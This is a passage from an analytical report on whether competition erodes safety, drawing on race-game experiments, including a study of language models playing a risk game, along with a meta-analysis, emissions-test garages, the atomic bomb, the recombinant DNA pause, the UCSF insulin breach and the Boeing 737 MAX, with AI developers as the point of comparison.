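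The evidence for an effect of the rival's last move is stronger, but it also depends on the method. In Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered regression, the coefficient is 0.28 (*p* = 0.057). That regression accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, so part of the larger figure may come from pairs settling into a shared habit. The researchers warn against treating any of these associations as causal. They also had no group that played without a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition increased Unsafe play.

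Players in this game risked only their own setbacks. A player who stayed Safe might lose the prize, but a rival's setback did not hurt them. In most of the race models, one company's disaster hurts every company, so each benefits less from being careful. But a shared risk also gives people a reason to consider the harm they might do to others, which this game left out. The experiment could understate or overstate how recklessly people would behave in a race with a shared risk.

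### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, a team that included both researchers, published a study of language models playing this game against copies of themselves. *Humans Are More Diverse* compared seven models with the human participants over the first five rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was 54%, close to the human rate of 56%, and the rates for three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

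These rates are not evidence about the companies that made the models, because OpenAI's two models differ by 37 percentage points and a short change to the instructions could shift the rate even more. When Pham and colleagues described the executive the model was playing as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, Unsafe play rose by between 50 and 98 points, depending on the model.

A model can also make a valid move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 37% of questions about the current state of the race and 22% of questions about how a move would change it. It is less clear how well the other models understood the game.

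The human players varied more than any of the models. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play. All eleven appeared among the humans, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fit one of just two patterns. A simulated race between copies of one model could therefore miss much of what people would do.

Pham and colleagues also used the human data to train a program to predict each player's next choice from the maximum risk, the round, the gap between the players and both players' last moves. The rival's last move was the most useful predictor. Even with the whole state of the race as input, the program's accuracy, averaged over Safe and Unsafe choices, was only 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

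### Does competition make people behave worse?

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, ran 45 online experiments at once to test whether competition affects moral behaviour. They invited research teams to submit designs, received 95 and picked 50 at random, of which 45 were ready to run. They then randomly assigned 18,123 Prolific participants, 39% of them students, to one of the experiments and to its competitive or non-competitive version.

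The teams interpreted the question very differently. In one experiment, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved and received £0.10 for each. Those in the competitive version got another £0.70 if they reported more than a randomly chosen opponent. The team measured bad behaviour by how much people exaggerated. In another experiment, participants moved sliders on a screen, and in the competitive version the best of 25 players won £10. Everyone then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity.

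On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse. The effect, measured by Cohen's *d*, was −0.086. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups divided by the normal variation among individuals, and researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a difference of 0.086 means that a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.144 to −0.027, so the average effect is probably real but very unlikely to be large.

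The effect varied much more between experiments than chance can explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. Competition clearly worsened behaviour in four experiments and clearly improved it in one. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three out of ten experimental designs.

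Huber and colleagues found that three features of the experiments together explained at most 6% of this variation: the kind of behaviour measured, whether winning paid money, and whether behaving badly helped people win. The last feature made no clear difference, which is surprising because cutting corners should be most tempting when it helps someone win. However, 45 experiments are too few to detect modest differences between types of experiment.

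The average may also slightly overstate the effect. Other teams had rated the designs before the data came in, and the better-rated half showed no clear effect of competition. In four experiments, dropout rates differed between the competitive and non-competitive versions, and excluding those four shrinks the average to about −0.065.

These results also give reason for caution about the AI race experiment, which used a single design. According to Huber and colleagues, a single experiment on their question with about 400 people could plausibly have produced any effect from −0.48 to 0.31. A researcher who ran only one could have concluded that competition makes people behave much less morally or that it makes them behave better.

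### Garages that pass failing cars

New York State's vehicle emissions tests offer evidence from real businesses with a legal duty to be careful, rather than from strangers playing online games for a few pounds. The state licenses private garages to test cars and fixes the price, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. When a garage does this, the driver avoids a repair bill and the garage keeps a customer whose servicing may be worth thousands of dollars a year, while other people breathe the pollution.

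In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Owners whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year, so garages risked losing customers by honestly failing their cars.

The researchers inferred cheating from pass rates rather than observing it directly. They compared similar cars, adjusting for mileage, age, make, model, area and the year of the test, and counted the other garages within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, of each garage. If garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars after these adjustments, leniency was a likely reason.

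Each additional nearby competitor raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points. Because 93% of cars passed anyway, and most of them presumably deserved to, the increase is best compared with the 7% that failed. Each extra competitor meant that roughly one in a hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. The first competitor had about three times this effect, or nearly four cars in a hundred, and later ones had less. Pass rates kept rising until about the fifth or sixth competitor.

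Leniency is not the only possible reason why garages in crowded areas might pass more cars, and Bennett and colleagues tested several alternatives.

| Possible objection | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring garages teach each other tricks | Look at garages that test only their owner's fleet and don't compete for customers | Pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbours |
| Garages without neighbours are too busy to help cars pass | Compare cars on which cheating is easy and hard | The effect appeared only where cheating was easy |
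| The 0.2-mile limit is arbitrary | Use distances from 0.1 to 1 mile, and driving times | The effect remained, but was smaller over longer distances |
| The fixed price differs between New York City and upstate | Compare garages on either side of the boundary | No clear difference |

Cheating on the test was easier with older cars. A car's computer stores a code when it detects a fault. A mechanic can erase the codes, but this resets several "readiness indicators", which take many miles of driving to become ready again. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two indicators not ready, while newer cars could have only one. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of the newer ones. Older cars also have more faults to hide, so the readiness rule may not account for the whole difference.

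Competition also had no clear effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. This fits the idea that garages cheat to keep customers who might otherwise leave.

The evidence for leniency is strong, but the size of the effect is less certain because garages choose where to open, lenient ones may do better in crowded areas, and Bennett and colleagues had no information about the cars' owners. Other research supports the claim that inspectors manipulate tests. Pierce and Snyder report in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

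Bennett and colleagues' figures support only a narrower version of their claim that new garages lead the "race to the bottom". New garages responded more strongly to competition, with each nearby competitor raising their pass rate by 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for established garages. But without any competitors nearby, new garages' pass rate was 0.96 points lower than that of established ones. By these estimates, a new garage became more lenient than an established one only when it had at least five nearby competitors, and the average was 1.6.

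### How large is the effect?

The average effect of competition is small in both the experiments and the garages. Most people behave much the same whether or not they are competing, and an extra garage nearby changes the result for very few cars. Knowing only that a company faces competition is therefore not enough to be confident that it will cut corners.

The effect seems larger when cheating is easy, when customers are ready to leave, and when a business gets its first close competitor. It may also be larger when a rival has just cut corners. These conditions often occur together, since a company whose rival has released a product early may also be about to lose customers to that rival. None of the studies measured their combined effect.

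A small effect can still matter when one company's lapse is enough to cause serious harm. Suppose each of five AI developers independently has a 10% chance of abandoning an important safeguard in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 41%. The average effect in Huber and colleagues' experiments would raise each company's chance to about 11.5% and the combined chance to 46%. An effect of −0.42, near the harmful end of their estimated range for different designs, would raise them to 19% and 65%. The race experiment offers tentative evidence that one lapse encourages others, in which case several companies might abandon the safeguard together.

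How well these findings apply to AI companies is uncertain. Participants in the online games were individuals who would never meet again, and their bonuses in the race experiment were at most £5. Executives have far more money at stake, but they also have reputations to protect, boards and employees who may object, and time to think. Larger stakes could make their conduct better or worse.

The garages are a closer comparison because they are businesses that compete for customers over many years, and much of the harm they cause falls on other people. The state enforced the law they worked under, revoking 66 licences and suspending 109 in 2010. Competition may have a larger effect on an AI company than it had on the garages if the company's safety promise is voluntary and nobody can penalise a breach. However, the garages' customers wanted them to cheat, whereas an unsafe AI product may harm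 the customers who buy it.

None of these studies tested whether promises are kept under competition. The players in the race could not tell each other what they intended to do, and the garages' duty to test honestly came from the law. Competition might change a company's behaviour less if the company has made a public promise and expects a penalty for breaking it.

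## The atomic bomb and the pause in gene splicing

Twice in the twentieth century, scientists tried to restrain their own work because they feared its consequences. Physicists who had helped build the atomic bomb failed to influence how the United States used it. Biologists who had learned to join genes from different organisms stopped some of their experiments for seven months and then worked under safety rules. Researchers at one university broke those rules during a race for a valuable gene.

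### Why physicists joined the bomb project

The US Army's Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came from Britain to work at its Los Alamos laboratory, recalled in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985) that he had convinced himself the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Germany from using one. He never imagined that they would drop it, even on Germany. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), a memorandum by seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, also called the fear of a German bomb "the main motivation" for the American effort. But this reason for starting the project was not a commitment to stop it, and Rotblat did not expect the army to end it when the German threat disappeared.

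His own reason weakened well before the war ended. According to Rotblat, who did not vouch for the exact words, General Leslie Groves, the project's director, said at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Rotblat also reasoned that if the Americans were taking so long, Germany was unlikely to finish first. In a passage reprinted in the biographical study *Joseph Rotblat*, he explained that he stayed because he could not rule out a German shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project long before. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

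Other scientists may not have known this. Franck and colleagues wrote in June 1945 that they had lived in "constant apprehension" about German progress until the last day of the war in Europe. Their original reason for the work therefore held until May 1945, but it cannot explain why they continued after that.

### Why the others stayed

In *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, John Holdren called Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Colleagues who had shared Rotblat's fear of Germany gave him several reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists put off debate about using the bomb until after the first test. Others believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, so they postponed their concerns until peace came. Some agreed that the work should have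 stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. A *Physics Today* article from the American Institute of Physics also points to inertia and the brutality of the war in the Far East.

Scientists who waited for the first bomb test, on 16 July 1945, left themselves only three weeks before the army dropped a bomb on Hiroshima.

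Rotblat's departure could not start a wider movement because he had to hide the reason for it. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the accusations were false, but the chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

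### How the decision left the scientists' hands

By mid-1945 the bomb was nearly finished, and the scientists in Chicago were debating how the government should use it. Franck and colleagues proposed that the United States first demonstrate it to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust on which any international agreement depended. They expected that without an agreement, an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the United States revealed the bomb. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

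Franck and colleagues believed that every country would want to prevent nuclear war and that only mistrust stood in the way, which makes this an assurance game. They did not think promises could solve it, because no country could risk its existence by trusting another's signature. They wanted international controllers to ration uranium ore or track every pound mined. If agreement proved impossible, they preferred to delay even a demonstration of the bomb, so that the United States could extend its lead before the race began.

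The Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson, had its own panel of senior scientists. It included some of the project's most influential scientists, such as Arthur Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos. The panel replied in the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Atomic Archive) that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It also gave up any special claim to the decision, saying that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems that atomic power raised.

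Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, tried to reach President Truman directly with a petition. In the first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, he asked Truman to rule out atomic attacks in that phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed. Szilard then weakened the request to win more support. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), the signers accepted that the United States might have to use the bomb if it had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Seventy people signed it, only eleven more than the first.

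Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the *Szilard Petition* (1945) before the attack on Hiroshima, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's page on it. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found official lists that sorted its signers into "Important" and "Not Important", and concluded that officials had probably used the lists for retaliation.

The signers told Truman that the decision was his. The army had needed their work to build the bomb, but once the bomb existed, the signers had little left to withhold.

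### A letter asking rivals to wait

In 1939, a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic research so that Germany could not use it. According to Time's *Doomsday*, scientists did not try to police themselves in this way again until 1974.

The biologists' concern began in 1971, when Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University was planning to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York State, telephoned Berg to object, fearing that the hybrid might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Pollack called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg postponed the work because he could not be certain that his staff were safe. But in 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed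 that researchers could copy foreign genes in bacteria by inserting them into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria reproduce. Soon several other groups were planning their own experiments.

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists throughout the world to join them in postponing two types of experiment. One would make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, or able to produce toxins, in ways that did not already occur. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself. They asked only for caution with other animal genes. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that the risk was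 "potential rather than demonstrated".

This was a commitment, because other biologists could tell whether an experiment was on the list. It was also temporary, and the signatories had already proposed a meeting to discuss what should follow. They included Boyer and Cohen, who were giving up a chance to exploit their own method before anyone else. However, they would keep their lead if all their rivals waited too.

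Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, written for a US bioethics commission, also reports no known violations. Nobody inspected laboratories, so someone may have broken the halt in secret. But a scientist would have had to publish a forbidden experiment to get much credit for it.

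### Rules with money behind them

In February 1975 about 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They included lawyers and 16 journalists, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. The participants decided, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict rules. An NIH committee immediately adopted their draft as interim rules, and the NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976.

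The guidelines assigned each kind of experiment a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice at P1 to airlocks and showers at P4. They also set levels of biological containment. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

The NIH paid for most gene-splicing research and could withdraw its money, so a scientist could have a good reason to obey the safety rules without believing in the danger. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had called the dangers "imaginary". After an environmental group discovered that the NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments, his gene-splicing grants stopped for five months while Harvard and the NIH investigated. The investigators found that he had followed the safety rules all along.

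Privately funded laboratories also followed the guidelines, although they did not have to. Cook-Deegan thinks scientists complied at first because they worried about safety, and later also because they could lose the public's trust if they broke the rules. Within a few years, members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on the subject, some of which would have imposed much stricter controls, but none became law.

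### The race for the insulin gene

Insulin gave biologists a stronger reason to hurry. People with diabetes were injecting animal insulin, which often caused allergic reactions, so a way to make human insulin in bacteria would be valuable. Time's *Shaping Life in the Lab* recounts that Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. The company supported one of the groups racing to make human insulin. Walter Gilbert led another at Harvard, and William Rutter and Howard Goodman led a third at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF).

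The UCSF researchers wanted to use a new plasmid, pBR322, as their vector, meaning the DNA that carries a gene into a bacterium. Under the guidelines, the NIH's director had to certify a vector before anyone used it. Cook-Deegan's history and the court findings it reprints give this sequence of events:

| Date in 1977 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-January | An NIH committee approves pBR322 but wants more data before certification; Axel Ullrich at UCSF starts using it |
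| 4 February | Ullrich and others learn that the director has not certified it |
| 2 March | Ullrich confirms that he has cloned the rat insulin gene |
| 9–15 March | Goodman discusses the work with the drug company Eli Lilly and with Genentech |
| 19 March | Ullrich destroys the bacteria |
| 18 April | The NIH certifies a different plasmid, pMB9 |
| 9 May | Rutter submits a paper to *Science* which states that the group used pMB9 |
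| 7 July | The NIH certifies pBR322 |
| 30 September | *Science* reports the breach |

It began as a mistake, because Ullrich had been in the United States for only six months, heard about the approval by telephone and did not realise that certification was a separate step. But his group continued the experiments for weeks after 4 February, and the university's own safety committee could find no satisfactory explanation for this.

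In 1995 a federal court went further in a patent dispute between the university and Eli Lilly. It found that the researchers had knowingly broken the rules and that the DNA sequences in their *Science* paper came from pBR322. Gilbert testified that the published fragments matched the earlier ones too closely for coincidence. He had been a competitor, but Ullrich and the university's own expert agreed that at least one match was very unlikely to be a coincidence. The court also found that Rutter had not been candid when he told a Senate subcommittee that commercial interests had played no part. Goodman's notes of a call to Genentech on 15 March included the words "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

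Lourie (1997), in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*, wrote for the appeals court that pBR322 "appears to have been used" but that breaking the NIH's rules had no bearing on whether the university deserved a patent. The university lost the disputed claims because its application did not adequately describe the human gene.

Officials did very little about the breach in 1977. Rutter testified that he telephoned the NIH's deputy director in March and that they agreed to destroy the bacteria without a formal disclosure. The university's safety committee heard rumours in May. The head of the NIH office responsible for the guidelines found out in September, when a reporter rang him. Both UCSF and the NIH investigated and took no further action.

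The NIH could be much tougher. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without the required approval. He lost several grants and resigned as head of his department.

The only clue outsiders had to the UCSF breach was the group's speed. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were asking how the group had finished so quickly when a Harvard group was taking considerably longer. According to the UCSF group's published account, it had cloned the gene and written the paper within three weeks of pMB9's certification. Cook-Deegan thinks that if the breach had become known that spring, while Congress was debating stricter controls, it might have led to a law.

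*A Scientific Race* (The Harvard Crimson, 1978) reported that Genentech and its partners had won the race for human insulin, announcing in September 1978 that they had produced it in bacteria.

### What an observer could have checked

Several differences between these cases were visible at the time, at least to people with access to the work.

| Feature | Atomic bomb, 1944–45 | Gene-splicing pause, 1974–75 | Insulin race, 1977 |
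|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | One Allied project, with Germany and then the Soviet Union as rivals | Laboratories in several countries | At least three groups |
| Funders | Governments at war or likely to become rivals | Largely the NIH and Britain's Medical Research Council | The NIH, with companies offering more |
| Cost of waiting | Possibly a longer war | A delay that everyone shared | Losing a scientific and commercial race |
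| Detecting a breach | Very hard, because the work was secret | Easier once someone published | Possible, but it took months |
| Who could stop the work | The President and the army | The scientists themselves | Laboratory heads and the NIH |

In most of the race models, adding competitors makes restraint harder. Yet many separate laboratories paused gene-splicing work, while a single atomic bomb project kept going. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during the gene-splicing controversy, describes molecular biologists as widely scattered but united in one profession, with a few public bodies paying for much of their work. These funders could put pressure on most of the scientists involved. No one had similar influence over both the United States and the Soviet Union.

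The biologists also controlled their own experiments. When Berg put off his work on SV40, that work stopped, whereas the bomb project continued after Rotblat left. Even if many more physicists had left, they could only have delayed a project that the army was determined to finish.

Nearly all the differences between these two cases favoured the biologists, so the cases cannot show which difference mattered most. The insulin race is more informative because it involved the same field and main funder, only two years after Asilomar, but the winner stood to gain much more. The rules had also become more complicated, which contributed to Ullrich's original mistake.

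### Was gene splicing an easy case?

When the pause began in 1974, scientists did not yet know that gene splicing would prove safe. Experience showed within a few years that the dangers were minimal, according to the National Library of Medicine. Scientists' earlier doubts about the danger should have made the pause harder to sustain, since people who think a hazard is imaginary have less reason to wait for others to study it. The technique's safety is therefore a weak explanation for the pause's success, though a sceptic could still say that the pause succeeded only because little money was at stake.

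The low risk helps explain why the rules lasted. The NIH could revise them as evidence came in, so scientists did not have to follow restrictions that seemed pointless indefinitely. The low risk also meant that the UCSF breach did no physical harm. With a dangerous organism, one laboratory's lapse could have caused the disaster that the others were trying to prevent.

The sceptic's point about money is stronger. The organisers of Asilomar wrote in the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* that they expected the technique to have significant practical uses, but nobody had yet found one. The UCSF researchers broke the rules when a valuable gene was within reach. But money probably doesn't explain everything they did. They kept using pBR322 in February, and the court's record of Goodman's talks with companies begins on 9 March, so scientific rivalry is a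 likelier motive for the first few weeks. Nearly all the physicists at Los Alamos kept working even though they had no product to sell.

The prospect of profit did not lead to widespread cheating either. Cook-Deegan counts only two known violations of the guidelines, the ones at UCSF and by Cline, but suspects there would have been more if the rules had been more burdensome or less flexible. The 1974 halt was far less demanding than a long restriction would have been, since it lasted seven months and covered two types of experiment. AI companies that agreed to slow down would already have valuable products and investors to satisfy, so their position would be more like that of the insulin researchers in 1977 than that of the biologists who signed Berg's letter.

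## The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing already had valuable products and investors to satisfy when it began developing the 737 MAX in 2011. The MAX was a new version of the 737, a short-haul airliner dating from the 1960s, and it sold faster than any earlier Boeing aircraft. Two MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Boeing's leaders said publicly that safety was their first priority. Beyond this stated intention, the company had specific legal duties to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves airliners for use in the United States.

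Much of the evidence comes from the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote using internal records and interviews. Boeing also admitted important facts in the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, a 2021 settlement in which prosecutors suspended a fraud charge.

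### The answer to Airbus

In December 2010 Boeing's European rival Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its existing short-haul jet with new engines meant to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. A month later James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees he did not expect to put new engines on the 737. He preferred to design a new aircraft for the end of the decade.

That spring the head of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, reportedly called Boeing's chief executive to warn that he was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. In July American ordered 260 of them but also pledged to buy 100 re-engined 737s, which Boeing had now decided to offer. Boeing launched the MAX in August with commitments for 496 aircraft. The committee cites an analyst who said a new design would have cost about $10 billion, compared with $3 billion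 for new engines.

Airlines could also save money if their 737 pilots needed little retraining. The FAA rates the training pilots need for a new version of an aircraft on a scale from Level A to Level E. Pilots can complete Level B on a computer in a few hours, while Level D generally requires a full-flight simulator. Boeing made Level B a design objective, and in December 2011 it agreed to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million for Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training. By 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. The commitment had a clear test and a penalty, but it concerned the cost of training.

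### How MCAS grew

The MAX's larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wings than the old ones. During a tight, high-speed turn that airline pilots would not normally make, the engines caused the nose to pitch up, and the FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft because of it. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail.

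MCAS read the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, from one of two sensors on the fuselage. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the original version would act only if a second kind of sensor also registered strong g-forces. Engineers later removed that condition so that MCAS could work at low speed, and a single faulty sensor could then set it off.

In March 2016, Boeing expanded MCAS to operate at speeds as low as Mach 0.2 (20% of the speed of sound), which included the speeds used around takeoff and landing. It had previously operated only between about Mach 0.6 and 0.8. Boeing also gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed, but did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

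In a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least six internal Boeing documents included the test result between 2015 and 2018. But the chief project engineer told the committee that when he approved the expansion of MCAS, he did not know about the test, that MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, or that it could activate repeatedly.

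### What regulators and pilots knew

In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training. A Boeing employee whom the FAA allowed to check the company's compliance on the agency's behalf also agreed.

One FAA group decided whether the MAX was airworthy, and a separate one, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided what training pilots would need. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Boeing told the training group in 2015 that MCAS worked only in high-speed turns. After MCAS was expanded in 2016, Boeing informed airworthiness staff but not the training group, which provisionally approved Level B training that August.

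In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed in a simulator that MCAS was operating at low speed. He told a colleague in a chat that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing admitted that the two men then hid the change from the training group and had it delete MCAS from its report. As a result, the manuals and training materials for US airlines did not mention the system. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022, so the company's admission does not establish his guilt.

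The MAX had an alert that was supposed to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing found that the alert did not work on more than 80% of the MAX fleet. The company planned to fix it in 2020, kept delivering aircraft, and did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash.

### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air MAX gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, suggested cutting electrical power to the stabilizer, and the crew landed safely. The captain's maintenance entry did not mention cutting the power. The next day a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

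Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, and calls Boeing the catalyst for the events that led to the crash. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that the investigators also blamed inadequate pilot training. The airline's failings do not excuse the design, because an airliner has to tolerate some imperfect maintenance and some confused crews.

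Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. On 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

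### Warnings inside and outside the company

The committee found many signs of trouble that Boeing employees could have seen before the first crash:

- Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the testing of the aircraft's electronics to save money.
- In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorized representatives who answered said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.
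- In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a computed airspeed reading that pilots could compare with the measured one, as on Boeing's 787. They objected to its cost and to the risk that it would require simulator training.
- In 2015 an authorized representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could make MCAS misbehave. After a test flight in 2016, another engineer asked if repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought not, while conceding that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the stabilizer badly out of position.
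- In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the MAX factory, wrote that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. Pierson testified that when he said the military would stop production over such problems, the general manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organization.

This list looks more conclusive in hindsight than it would have in 2018. The committee received about 600,000 pages of records, and any large engineering project raises worries that prove unfounded. The survey result is also hard to interpret without figures from a manufacturer whose aircraft did not crash, and Pierson's warning concerned factory quality rather than MCAS. But the questions about the sensor and repeated activation were about the actual fault, and answering them would have taken only another analysis.

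Outsiders knew much less, but they could have read the National Transportation Safety Board's 2014 findings on the battery fires that had grounded Boeing's 787 the year before. The board, which investigates US transportation accidents, criticized both Boeing's safety assumptions and the FAA's oversight. In July 2014 Boeing announced that existing 737 pilots would not need a simulator course for the MAX, two years before the FAA made even a provisional decision. In 2015 Boeing settled with the FAA over safety and quality problems.

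These were good reasons to distrust Boeing's assurances and to question how closely the FAA was checking them, but no one could have learned from them that MCAS was dangerous. After the Lion Air crash, outsiders knew that the system existed and that pilots had not been prepared for it, so continued trust in the aircraft was much harder to justify.

### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

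Boeing's handling of MCAS resembles, in some ways, the decisions that led to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that engineers and managers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had come over several years to accept O-ring damage that the original design did not allow. She called this the normalization of deviance and argued that managers had not knowingly risked the crew's lives.

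| Earlier flight | Damage to the O-rings | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Tests suggested that a ring could lose more than this and still seal |
| February 1984 | Gas eroded primary rings in two joints | Engineers treated limited erosion as an acceptable risk |
| January 1985 | In the coldest launch yet, soot passed two primary rings | Engineers called this undesirable but acceptable |
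| April 1985 | A primary ring failed and gas reached the backup ring | NASA restricted launches, then waived the restriction for each flight |

At first, the standard allowed no damage to the rings from hot gas. After 1981, it allowed erosion within a tested margin. By 1985, engineers were accepting gas getting past the first ring, provided the second one held. Each safe landing seemed to confirm the latest standard, and the next decision started from there. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the disaster, objected to officials describing partial erosion as a safety margin, because the rings were never meant to erode.

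On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting. They had little data on cold launches, and NASA managers pointed to inconsistencies in their argument. Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers, who had to show that the launch was unsafe because so many people had already accepted O-ring damage as normal.

### Drift or concealment?

Parts of the MAX story fit Vaughan's account. Boeing expanded MCAS in steps, and employees seem to have treated each new version as a modest change to a system they had already judged acceptable. The ten-second test result appeared in one document after another, but no one redesigned the system. An internal FAA review drafted in February 2019 found that Boeing had complied with the regulations, so even a regulator did not see some of the worst decisions as violations.

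But NASA's engineers discussed the O-ring damage openly in formal reviews, and the people who approved each launch had much of the evidence. Boeing's chief project engineer approved a more powerful MCAS without knowing its main weakness. Airlines also had no record of MCAS faults in flight before October 2018 that could have made them seem normal. Boeing's 2013 plan to avoid describing MCAS as new was meant to prevent extra scrutiny, which is different from growing used to a risk in good faith.

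The two official accounts disagree about how widespread concealment was at Boeing. The committee describes a "culture of concealment" there. The U.S. Department of Justice stated that the deception was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it, noting that other employees had told airworthiness officials about the expansion. The prosecutors examined a narrower offence, the deception of the training group, while the committee also considered the broken alert and the 2013 plan.

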